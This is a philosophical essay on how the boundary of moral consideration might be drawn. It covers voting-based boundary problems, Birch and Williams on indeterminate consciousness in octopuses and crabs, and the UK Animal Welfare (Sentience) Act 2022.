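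Finding the boundary of moral consideration by asking for preferences is circular, because it requires first drawing another boundary around the minds to ask. The two boundaries don't have to match. Most people think newborn babies count morally, for example, though nobody asks babies to vote. But a mind that isn't asked has to rely on others to care about it, so the choice of whom to ask can settle whether it counts.

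### Who votes on who votes

Democratic theorists face the same difficulty in deciding who gets to vote. Arrhenius (2004), in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, gives the example of a treaty about Northern Ireland. The people of Northern Ireland could vote on it by themselves, or together with the rest of the United Kingdom, or with the Irish Republic as well. A Unionist and an Irish nationalist may both be committed democrats and still reject each other's choice of electorate. An earlier vote to choose the electorate wouldn't help, because that vote would need an electorate too.

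The political scientist Frederick Whelan, who named this the boundary problem in 1983, concluded that democratic theory can't solve it. Voting is a way for a group to make decisions, so there has to be a group before anyone can vote.

Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson (2021), in *The Problem(s) of Constituting the Demos*, reply that a decision needn't be "democratic all the way down". Suppose a king, just before he gives up power, decrees that everyone will have a fair chance to argue and vote, and the people then decide something unanimously. Their decision seems democratic even though nobody voted on the decree. Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson would choose the electorate by asking what makes democracy valuable. If democracy is valuable because people should have a say in what affects them, the people affected should vote.

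This seems right about citizens, but it helps less with minds. Some people value voting because large groups often get the right answer. If three people judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time, and larger groups do better. As Arrhenius notes, this would be a reason to give votes to people who are likely to judge well. But someone who thinks the vote sets the boundary can't reason like this, because on that view there is no right answer before the vote. And if standing should go to the beings affected, someone has to say which beings can be affected in a way that matters, which is close to what the vote was supposed to decide.

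In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2020) discusses AI systems that would act on society's combined ethical views. He argues that society has no single combined view, because the result depends on three decisions that designers must make before the system starts: whose views count, how to measure them, and how to combine them. The procedure can revise these decisions later, as when men in the United States voted to let women vote, but the first electorate decides whether that happens. Even if only humans are included, designers face hard choices about children under 15, who make up about a quarter of humanity, and future generations, who could vastly outnumber everyone alive.

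People who already have standing may be slow to share it. In a chapter of *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (Fung and Gray, 2024), Robert Goodin recalls that before Britain's Reform Act of 1832, the *Poor Man's Guardian* expected that those who gained the vote would help others gain it. Once middle-class people had the vote, they were in no hurry to help.

### A hundred humans and twenty outsiders

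Suppose a community of 100 humans is deciding whether to admit a group of 20 outsiders, and that admission brings a vote as well as moral consideration. Forty-five favour admission and 55 oppose it, so the outsiders stay out. Now suppose that the same 20 joined long ago and already vote. The humans' views are the same, but all 20 favour their own inclusion, so 65 of 120 voters approve and the group stays in.

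Both boundaries ratify themselves. Nobody has miscounted or changed their mind, and majority rule gives no reason to prefer one electorate to the other.

The choice of electorate doesn't always matter this much. If fewer than 40 of the humans were in favour, the outsiders would lose even if they all voted for themselves. If more than 60 were in favour, the outsiders would get in even if they all voted against it. In general, if there are g outsiders, their votes can change the result only when the number of humans in favour is between

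> (100 − g)/2 and (100 + g)/2

With more than 100 outsiders, this range covers every possible division of human opinion.

The size of the group is a particular problem when its members are artificial systems, because their owners can copy them. Suppose there are only eight outsiders, all of them programs. If they vote for themselves, 53 of 108 voters approve, just short of a majority, and they lose their place. But if their owner copies each program once before the vote, 61 of 116 approve and they keep it. Someone therefore has to decide whether two copies of a program count as two voters or one.

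Baum sees a dilemma in giving AIs the vote. If every copy of an AI has a vote, copies could easily outvote everyone else. But denying AIs the vote only because there are so many of them would be like apartheid, under which South Africa's white minority disenfranchised the black majority. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum warns that people could also influence the result by changing who makes up society, for example through fertility policy or genocide.

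A vote on who counts can also fail to settle the boundary if everyone admitted gets a vote. Suppose 55 of the 100 humans want to admit 20 artificial systems, but the systems' makers have trained them to say that they don't count. When only the humans vote, 55 of 100 approve, so the systems are admitted. In the next vote, all 20 systems vote against their own inclusion, only 55 of 120 voters approve, and the systems are excluded. The humans, voting alone again, would then readmit them.

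### Voting on criteria or on cases

Fixing who votes may not be enough to determine the answer. Suppose three judges agree that a mind counts only if it is both sentient, meaning it can have good or bad experiences, and an agent, meaning it pursues its own goals. They disagree about whether a particular mind meets these conditions.

| | Sentient? | Agent? | Counts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First judge** | yes | yes | yes |
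| **Second judge** | yes | no | no |
| **Third judge** | no | yes | no |
| **Majority** | yes | yes | no |

The mind counts if the judges vote on each condition and then apply their rule, but it is excluded by two to one if they vote on the mind itself, even though each judge is consistent. The gap between the two kinds of vote can be very wide in a larger group. Out of 100 voters, 51 could think the mind is sentient and 51 could think it is an agent, while only two think it is both.

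Neither way of voting is obviously better. Judges who vote on the conditions can explain their decision coherently, but they admit a mind that most of them would leave out. If they vote on the case instead, the decision matches what most of them concluded, but they can't explain it by the majority's view on each condition, since a majority thinks the mind meets each one.

Economists study votes like these under the name of group identification. In the most common version, as Cho and Ju (2017) describe it, everyone has an opinion about who belongs to a group, and a rule turns these opinions into a single list of members. In *Group Identification*, Miller looks for rules that give the same list whether people vote on membership directly or split the question into two. Under these rules, one opinion decides whether a given individual is a member. Only one of the rules treats all voters alike,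 and it lets each individual decide for itself whether it belongs.

Self-declaration is not a suitable way to decide which minds count, though it may suit a census question about ethnicity. It would exclude crabs, which can't declare themselves moral patients, and include any one-line program written to print that claim.

A theorem by Asa Kasher and Ariel Rubinstein shows a further difficulty if the list has to include somebody and leave somebody out. Unless one person dictates the whole list, the rule must break one of two modest requirements. Consensus requires the list to follow everyone's opinion about an individual when they all agree. Independence requires each individual's place to depend only on opinions about that individual. Saporiti (2011) gives a direct proof in *A Proof for ‘Who is a J’ Impossibility Theorem*. Majority voting, for example, fails when three people each admit only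 themselves. Each loses by two to one, so the list is empty, although everyone agreed that somebody belonged on it.

The order of voting can matter as well. Baum describes a paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, and it is easy to apply to minds. Suppose three people are choosing among three boundaries:

- Ruth would most like to protect only mammals. Her second choice is to add octopuses, and her last is to add both octopuses and crabs.
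- Sam would most like to add octopuses. His second choice is to add both, and his last is to protect only mammals.
- Tess would most like to add both. Her second choice is to protect only mammals, because she thinks that admitting octopuses without crabs is arbitrary, and her last is to do exactly that.

Ruth and Tess prefer protecting only mammals to adding octopuses. Ruth and Sam prefer adding octopuses to adding both. But Sam and Tess prefer adding both to protecting only mammals, so the group's preferences form a cycle. If they vote between two of the boundaries and then between the winner and the third, whichever boundary they leave until last will win. They could also consider how strongly each person feels, but then somebody would have to compare the strength of Ruth's feelings with Tess's.

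### Asking the humans who are here now

Letting the humans alive now decide which minds count already gives standing to humans and denies it to every other animal. Humans may well choose to protect other animals, but an octopus's interests affect the result only if humans care about them. One argument for the proposal is that someone has to start, and the king's decree shows that an electorate isn't illegitimate just because nobody voted for it. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition also starts with the humans alive now, although it uses their idealised wishes.

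Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, compares extrapolating only the wishes of humans to extrapolating only those of men, or only those of the chief executive of an AI company. Either might turn out, on reflection, to care about everyone equally, but few people would accept the arrangement, because everyone else would be taking a serious risk. Moret reports that Yudkowsky thinks it would be unfair for programmers to side with people who want animals included against people who don't. Moret replies that Yudkowsky also thinks it would be unfair to leave out powerless humans, such as children and people who have never heard of AI, and that animals are powerless in the same way.

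The comparison with men works only if animals are moral patients, so it won't persuade someone who doubts that they are. But the doubter can't treat a humans-only vote as a neutral test either. Moret considers the objection that giving animals standing would be undemocratic because most people would probably vote against it, and replies that the objection assumes only humans have a claim to representation. This is the same disagreement as the one between the electorates of 100 and 120, and holding the vote won't resolve it.

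### Asking everyone affected

A more generous proposal would include every being the decision might affect. The idea goes back to a maxim of Roman law, that what touches all must be approved by all. Warren (2017) writes in *The All Affected Interests Principle* that it has entered democratic theory over the last several decades. Arrhenius shows its appeal with an imaginary referendum in which Americans choose between testing nuclear bombs over Nevada and testing them near the Mexican border, where the wind would carry the fallout into Mexico. If only Americans vote, they can choose to harm only Mexicans, so it seems clear that Mexicans should have a say.

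Goodin developed the idea in 2007, and Lagerspetz examines his argument in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* (2015). Often nobody can tell who is affected until the decision has been made. If the Americans choose Nevada, the fallout reaches no Mexicans, but it would be absurd to conclude that Mexicans had no claim to vote. Goodin therefore includes everyone any possible decision could affect, and concludes that ideally we should "give virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world". He admits that this isn't practical, but thinks real arrangements should approximate it.

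Whelan objects that someone must first decide who is affected, which starts the regress again. Arrhenius replies that this doesn't take a vote, because a theory of people's interests, together with the facts about what each option would do to them, can settle who is affected. The regress also stops once everybody is included.

Neither reply works so well for minds. Boiling water affects both a crab and a carrot. To say that only the crab is affected in the relevant way, people must already believe that it has interests of a kind the carrot lacks. A realist can say that this belief is simply true. But if human preferences settle which interests count, the voters would have to settle that before they could draw up the list of voters. And if Tomasik is right to give even electrons a little weight, it is unclear where "everybody" stops.

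Goodin thinks it does no harm to include too many voters, because those with nothing at stake will vote at random and cancel each other out. Lagerspetz objects that such people often vote from prejudice or a wish to interfere, and imagines a vote on a decision that affects 1,000 people but not the other million voters. Even random votes don't cancel out reliably. If the million voted by tossing coins, the gap between the two sides would have a standard deviation of 1,000 votes, and they would outvote the 1,000 affected people about one time in six, even if those 1,000 all voted the same way.

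### Speaking for beings that can't answer

Most of the beings that might be affected can't answer a survey. Baum thinks researchers could watch how cows and frogs behave or scan their brains, but would have to make sweeping assumptions to infer the animals' values from this. For beings that don't exist yet, and for things with no brain and hardly any behaviour, the only option may be a proxy who tries to say what they would want.

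Lagerspetz thinks that proxies for future generations may lead to better decisions but don't let those generations take part, because people who don't yet exist can't authorise anyone to represent them. Crabs can't authorise a proxy either, and whoever appoints one for them also has to say what the proxy should look for. A proxy who believes that crabs feel nothing may report that they have no preference about being boiled, while one who believes they feel pain will vote against boiling them. People who disagree about whether crabs count will, for the same reason, disagree about which proxy to appoint.

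Someone also has to decide how many votes the proxies get. One vote per crab would give crabs enormous power, while a single vote for all crabs would give them almost none. Anyone who proposes proxies therefore has to assume that a being has something to represent, and how much its preferences should weigh against everyone else's.

Moret would extend extrapolated volition to every sentient being. An extremely powerful AI would make detailed models of squirrels' minds as well as human ones, then give the models more knowledge and better reasoning without changing the squirrels themselves. Moret admits that nobody knows what an improved squirrel would want, but he expects that almost any sentient being would want to avoid intense suffering. He also expects that counting this wish directly would protect animals and digital minds better than relying on human concern.

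Beings that don't exist yet would gain standing once they existed. If the AI instead tried to satisfy whoever would exist after it acted, it could create vast numbers of digital minds with very simple wishes and ignore everyone else.

This proposal assumes that sentience is enough for moral standing. Moret defends the assumption by saying that sentience is widely accepted as sufficient for being a moral patient, and doesn't expect extrapolation to discover it. Since nobody can be sure which beings are sentient, he would include any with a non-negligible chance of sentience. But someone has to decide which chances are negligible. A threshold of one in a hundred might include crabs, and lowering it to one in a million might add thermostats. And if Birch is right that it can be indeterminate whether an octopus has conscious experiences, it isn't clear what it would mean to assign a probability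 to the octopus being sentient.

Moret isn't certain that people should try to carry out the proposal. Opponents might react so strongly that animals ended up worse off. An AI built to value digital minds might also create huge numbers of them and, through some small error, fail to detect their suffering.

### Unfair boundaries and indefinite ones

Leaving a mind out of the electorate may be unfair to it, but doesn't make the resulting boundary ill defined. If only men voted, and 90 out of 100 of them decided that women's interests didn't count, the boundary would be well defined even though it was grossly unfair. A fair vote can also fail to give an answer, because even if every being with a claim to a vote had one, their preferences could form a cycle like those of Ruth, Sam and Tess.

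The vote about the 20 outsiders has a definite result once someone fixes the electorate. The result is indefinite only if there is no good reason to choose one electorate over the other. Whether excluding the outsiders is unfair depends on who they are. Excluding 20 people from the next village is probably unfair, but excluding 20 thermostats isn't. The numbers are the same in both cases, so judging whether the procedure is unfair requires already having a view about which minds count. Someone who rejects moral realism can still have such a view and object to the exclusion because of what it does to the villagers.

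Correcting one fault can make the other worse. Giving crabs a proxy may be fairer to them, but the result will then depend on what the proxy should say, which is disputed. Letting Ruth decide everything would remove the circularity but leave octopuses and crabs without any protection.

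## How to act when nothing settles the boundary

A cook with a live crab and a pan of boiling water must decide what to do with the crab, even if no theory, survey or vote has settled whether crabs count morally. Philosophers have proposed rules for people in this position. Which rule makes sense depends partly on whether the question has an unknown answer or no answer.

### Waiting for evidence

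Robert Williams's *Indeterminate Oughts* (2017) compares two versions of a story about a promise. In both, a woman may have promised at a party to vote for Mary, and has since learned that Fred has much better policies. In the first version, she can't remember what she said, but she could ask the other guests. In the second, she remembers every word, but her words were ambiguous and she was just drunk enough to make it a borderline case of promising, so the guests couldn't tell her anything useful. Wondering and looking for evidence seem out of place once she knows there is no fact to find.

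The same difference matters for minds. Suppose a laboratory technician has one dose of anaesthetic for an injured mouse and an injured octopus. The dose would spare the mouse two hours of pain or the octopus three, and if the octopus feels anything, an hour of its pain is as bad as an hour of the mouse's. If there is a fact about whether the octopus feels anything, and she thinks there is a 50% chance that it does, treating it prevents an expected 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 hours of pain, so she should treat the mouse. If a new experiment raised her confidence above two-thirds, she should treat the octopus.

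Now suppose she knows everything about both animals, including that the octopus has Birch's function F but not the human mechanism N. If Birch is right about the word "conscious", it is indeterminate whether the octopus is conscious. No experiment could help her, and it isn't clear what a 50% probability that the octopus is conscious would mean.

Philosophers who think vague words have exact but unknowable boundaries would say that she is uncertain after all and can go back to the calculation. Williams doubts that this works for moral words. On Timothy Williamson's version of the theory, nobody can know the boundaries because tiny changes in how people use a word would move them. But Williams thinks that if two communities applied "permissible" to different acts, they would be disagreeing about what is permissible, not using the word in two senses. If so, usage doesn't move the boundary of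 "permissible", and Williamson's explanation fails for it. Street would say that the two communities meant different things by the word.

Real cases usually involve both uncertainty and indeterminacy. Nobody yet knows whether octopuses have F, so research could still show that they lack it and aren't conscious in either sense of the word. Williams accepts that people in this position need a theory that handles both problems together, but doesn't offer one.

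### Making up one's mind

Williams considers several approaches to pure indeterminacy. The one he develops himself has this rule:

> A choice is permissible for the person making it if and only if it is not determinately wrong.

The technician should spare the octopus if "conscious" refers to F, but the mouse if it refers to N and only conscious pain counts. Each choice is right on one meaning, so neither is determinately wrong and she may make either. She may not pour the dose down the sink, because that would be wrong on both meanings.

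The technician's choice differs from an ordinary tie between equally good options, which a small bonus to either one would settle. An extra minute of relief for the mouse wouldn't settle what the technician should do, just as someone torn between giving to an arts charity and a homeless charity will usually stay torn if one of them would get an extra penny.

Williams also thinks that the person choosing between the animals has to make up her mind, which means resolving to treat similar cases the same way from then on. Otherwise she could do determinate harm. Suppose she is about to give the mouse its two hours of relief, but then decides that the octopus is conscious and sets the dose aside for it. A colleague offers to swap that dose for a weaker one, which would give the mouse only one hour. She accepts, because she has since decided that the octopus isn't conscious. The mouse gets one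 hour instead of two and the octopus gets nothing, which is worse than her original plan whatever "conscious" means.

Williams defends the rule by arguing that people who stay neutral can't blame someone who follows it and spares the octopus. To blame her, they would have to claim that sparing it was wrong, which takes a side on a question that has no answer. Williams still thinks she should feel uneasy, because her way of deciding could just as easily have led to the opposite decision, which she would now call wrong. Even if it gave a good result this time, it is too unreliable to depend on.

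A conscientious person therefore avoids such decisions when she can. Williams imagines someone who has promised to bring a bower bird something blue and has only a blue spoon and a greenish-blue fork. The rule permits either, but she should bring the spoon, because bringing it would definitely keep the promise. If the dose would give each animal exactly two hours, the mouse would be like the spoon. Sparing it would be right whether "conscious" meant F or N, while sparing the octopus would be right only if it meant F. With two hours for the mouse against three for the octopus, neither choice is right under both meanings.

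### Four rules for a mouse and an octopus

Birch considers four rules for treating animals that are neither determinately conscious nor determinately non-conscious. The last three apply wherever such an animal may suffer. If the mouse is determinately conscious and the octopus isn't, the technician should spare these animals:

| Rule | Two hours each | Two hours for the mouse, three for the octopus |
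|---|---|---|
| **1. Choose either way and stay consistent** | either | either, unless she has already chosen in a similar case |
| **2. Treat the octopus fully as conscious** | either | octopus |
| **3. Do so, but give the mouse absolute priority** | mouse | mouse |
| **4. Do so, but give the mouse extra weight** | mouse | mouse if its weight is above 1.5, octopus if below |

The first rule is Birch's adaptation of Williams. Birch thinks this rule might be acceptable if only a few animals were borderline cases, since one arbitrary decision would then rarely matter again. But if every animal with F and without N is indeterminate, the technician's decision about one octopus also commits her on birds, reptiles, fish and perhaps robots, whenever their interests conflict with a mammal's. Birch says "queasiness" is too weak a word for the discomfort of letting so much depend on a decision she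 could just as easily have made the other way.

The second rule follows a common approach to uncertainty. When people don't know whether an animal is conscious and their practices may be causing it severe suffering, Birch thinks there is a strong case for erring on the side of treating it as conscious. Under this rule the technician spares the octopus its three hours, and may toss a coin if the hours are equal. Birch objects that this ignores determinacy. If someone could save only one of two beings from torture, and only one of them was determinately conscious, it would seem wrong to treat them as equals. A rule that used determinacy only to break ties would meet this objection when the stakes were equal. But it would still favour the octopus over a difference of one minute, which gives determinacy almost no importance.

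Under the third rule the mouse always takes priority. Its two hours would outweigh three hundred hours for the octopus, or three hours for each of a thousand octopuses. Many people will find this hard to accept, but Birch's objection is that the rule favours animals simply for sharing humans' neural machinery. The fourth rule favours them too, but less strongly. It also requires the technician to choose a number for the extra weight, and nobody seems to have a good reason for choosing 1.4, which would spare the octopus, over 1.6, which would spare the mouse.

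### The reflective bird

Birch shows what is wrong with favouring one's own machinery by imagining a bird species that evolves a human-level ability to examine its own experiences and think about ethics. The birds form a concept of consciousness as humans did, but in their brains a different mechanism, N\*, performs the function F. Their concept therefore refers indeterminately to F and N\*, and humans have F but not N\*.

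If one of these birds adopts the first rule and consistently chooses to treat every being without N\* as non-conscious, it gives a human's interests no more priority than those of a being that behaves like a human but feels nothing. Under the third rule, it would always relieve a sparrow's pain before a child's. Only the second rule would require it to treat humans fully as conscious, and that rule ignores determinacy. Birch concludes that people who accept this kind of materialism are stuck between two bad options. He adds that this is a reason to hope, but not to believe, that some other theory of consciousness is true.

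The story is awkward for anyone who treats the boundary as a free choice. If humans may draw it around N because nothing settles where it goes, the bird may draw it around N\* for the same reason. The bird has made no factual error and doesn't contradict itself. Yet few people would accept that the bird may ignore a child's pain because the child has the wrong kind of neurons. If the child has a fair complaint against the bird, an octopus seems to have the same complaint against humans, even though the octopus can't express it.

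A defender of free choice can reply that humans may condemn the bird by their own standards. Like Anna's concern for mice, a person's concern for children needn't depend on everyone sharing it. But the bird can condemn humans by its own standards too, so this reply doesn't excuse leaving out the octopus. A tougher defender might say that humans and birds would be in conflict and neither would be mistaken. That is consistent, but people would have to give up their conviction that the bird is mistaken about children in order to keep the theory that humans may choose whether octopuses count.

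A better reply is that the unease is one of the attitudes that can guide the choice. Someone who dislikes excluding beings just because their neurons are different has a reason in her own values to draw the boundary around F. Nothing outside her values settles the matter, but she can't choose N as casually as she might choose an ice cream flavor. The story won't change the mind of someone who doesn't share the dislike.

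Self-interest wouldn't be enough to protect the octopus. Humans and birds might agree to draw the boundary around F so that neither could exclude the other. But they would be just as safe if they agreed to include every being with N or N\*, and the octopus has neither. To prefer the first agreement, they would have to care about something besides their own safety.

### What an agreement can change

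Countries deal with the vagueness of adulthood by agreeing on a voting age, and people might hope to do the same for minds whose moral status is unclear. *Moral Indeterminacy, Normative Powers and Convention* (Dougherty 2016) explains when an agreement can give a moral question a definite answer.

He imagines a neighbourhood with no rule about how late a noisy party may go on. Noise at eight in the evening is fine and noise at three in the morning isn't, but a party that is still noisy at half past eleven is a borderline case. This is unpleasant for everyone, because the host can't give her neighbours a good reason for stopping then and not earlier, and they don't know whether to resent her. Then all the residents agree that parties may be noisy until midnight. Each of them gives up any claim to quiet before midnight and takes on a duty to stop by then, so a noisy party at half past eleven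 becomes definitely permissible.

Midnight might gradually become the usual time without the residents holding a meeting. Dougherty thinks the effect is the same if everyone accepts it and everyone knows that everyone does. If the neighbours only put up with the noise grudgingly, nothing has changed morally. An unjust convention may not have this effect either, for example if an oppressed group accepts it only because its members have learned to defer to their oppressors. People who openly object keep their claims, unless they accept majority voting as a way to settle such things. The voting age seems to pass these tests fairly well, since many people who would prefer a different age accept that a parliament may set it.

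Minds whose moral status is in doubt raise a further problem for settling the boundary by agreement, because people can give up only their own claims. Dougherty gives the example of a foetus at a stage when it is a borderline case of a moral person. He thinks it is then indeterminate whether ending its life is permissible, and this doesn't depend on the claims of the people who might make an agreement. They could bind themselves not to perform abortions at that stage, though he points out that this would deprive women of a valuable freedom. They could also agree not to punish anyone for such abortions, but their agreement couldn't make the abortions definitely permissible.

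The same reasoning applies to the octopus. If the laboratory's staff all promise never to leave an injured octopus without pain relief, they definitely have a duty to provide it. If they agree that octopuses needn't have any, they are trying to give up a claim that would belong to the octopus. They can agree not to blame each other, but whether they are wronging the octopus remains as indeterminate as before. Even the promise to provide relief can do harm when there is only one dose, because keeping it would leave the mouse without any.

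If humans decide which minds count, one could equally assume that a mind starts inside the boundary or outside it. Someone could object that an octopus has no claims until people grant it some, so the staff have nothing to give up, but this assumes that the octopus starts outside. In Laham's studies, people drew larger moral circles when they decided what to exclude than when they decided what to include.

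### Crabs and octopuses in British law

In Britain, legislators recently had to draw a line through some of these doubtful cases. The government commissioned Birch, Burn and three colleagues to write *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans* (2021), which drew on more than 300 studies. The researchers looked for eight signs of sentience in cephalopods, such as octopuses, squid and cuttlefish, and decapods, such as crabs, lobsters and shrimps. The signs included nerve cells that detect damage, a willingness to trade danger against reward, and behaviour showing that an injured animal values painkillers.

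The researchers had high or very high confidence that octopuses show seven of the eight signs, which they called very strong evidence, and that true crabs show five, which they called strong evidence. For nautiluses and penaeid shrimps, they had that much confidence about only one sign, mainly because hardly anyone had studied these animals. They found no clear evidence in any group that a sign was missing.

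Birch and colleagues nevertheless recommended protecting all cephalopods and all decapods. They argued that a law covering only true crabs would confuse people and make protection depend on which species scientists had chosen to study. They also pointed out that British law protects less-studied mammals as well as laboratory rats.

The recommendation therefore went beyond what the experiments had found. The experiments showed, for instance, how octopuses behave after an injury. The reviewers decided which signs to look for, how many would count as strong evidence, and how far to generalise from one species to another. These decisions may all have been sensible. But none of the eight signs requires a neocortex, so someone who thought consciousness is N could have accepted every result and still left out both groups. If it is indeterminate whether "conscious" refers to F or N, more experiments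 of this kind couldn't show that such a person was wrong.

Ministers described the outcome more simply. A journal notice, also titled *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans*, quotes the animal welfare minister, Lord Goldsmith, as saying, "The science is now clear that crustaceans and molluscs can feel pain". The review hadn't assessed snails or mussels, which are also molluscs, and its authors had warned that no single sign of sentience is conclusive.

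The UK Parliament then set the boundary where the reviewers had suggested. The *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022* defines "animal" as any vertebrate other than *Homo sapiens*, any cephalopod mollusc and any decapod crustacean. The definition leaves out humans, so it isn't a list of everything that matters morally. The Act set up an Animal Sentience Committee, which may report on whether the government has had "all due regard" to the ways a policy might harm animals' welfare. A minister must respond to each report within three months, not counting long parliamentary breaks.

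The Act recognises crabs as sentient, but it doesn't forbid cooks to boil them alive or make cruelty to any of these animals an offence. When the government added crabs and octopuses, it said there would be no direct impact on shellfish catching or restaurants, according to TRT World's *Lobsters, octopi, crabs recognised as ‘sentient beings’ by UK bill*.

Other British laws draw the line elsewhere. In January 2026 the committee compared the definitions of "animal" in ten of them, in the Animal Sentience Committee's *welfare implications of legislative differences in the definition of ‘animals’*. Three of the ten cover these captive animals as follows:

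| | Sentience Act 2022 | Animal Welfare Act 2006 | Scientific Procedures Act 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mouse** | yes | yes | yes |
| **Octopus** | yes | no | yes |
| **Crab** | yes | no | no |

A scientist can therefore carry out a painful experiment on a crab without the licence required for the same experiment on an octopus. The committee called such differences "unjustifiable on scientific grounds" and recommended using the 2022 definition throughout. Some differences between laws are reasonable. The Dangerous Wild Animals Act, for example, covers scorpions for a different reason. But if Parliament regards both octopuses and crabs as sentient, it is hard to see why a law against needless suffering in laboratories should protect octopuses but not crabs.

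Ministers can extend the 2022 Act's definition to further invertebrates if both Houses of Parliament approve. Removing crabs or adding an artificial system would require another Act. To extend the Animal Welfare Act 2006 to more animals, the authority must be satisfied on scientific evidence that they can experience pain or suffering, a condition Birch and colleagues quote. The 2022 Act has no such condition. According to its explanatory notes, *Commentary on provisions of Act*, a minister who considers a type of invertebrate sentient may add it but doesn't have to.

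Insects are the most likely next case. In late November 2026, 126 academics and professionals published an open letter asking ministers for consistent protection of the animals Parliament has already recognised, and for a clear way of considering others. Veit (2026) says in *Breaking News* that he signed it because evidence of sentience in some insects is growing, but no established process determines when that evidence should lead to a formal review. A regular process would stop ministers from ignoring the evidence, but they would still have to decide how much is enough. If bees turned out to have F without N, ministers would also have to decide whether F is what they care about.
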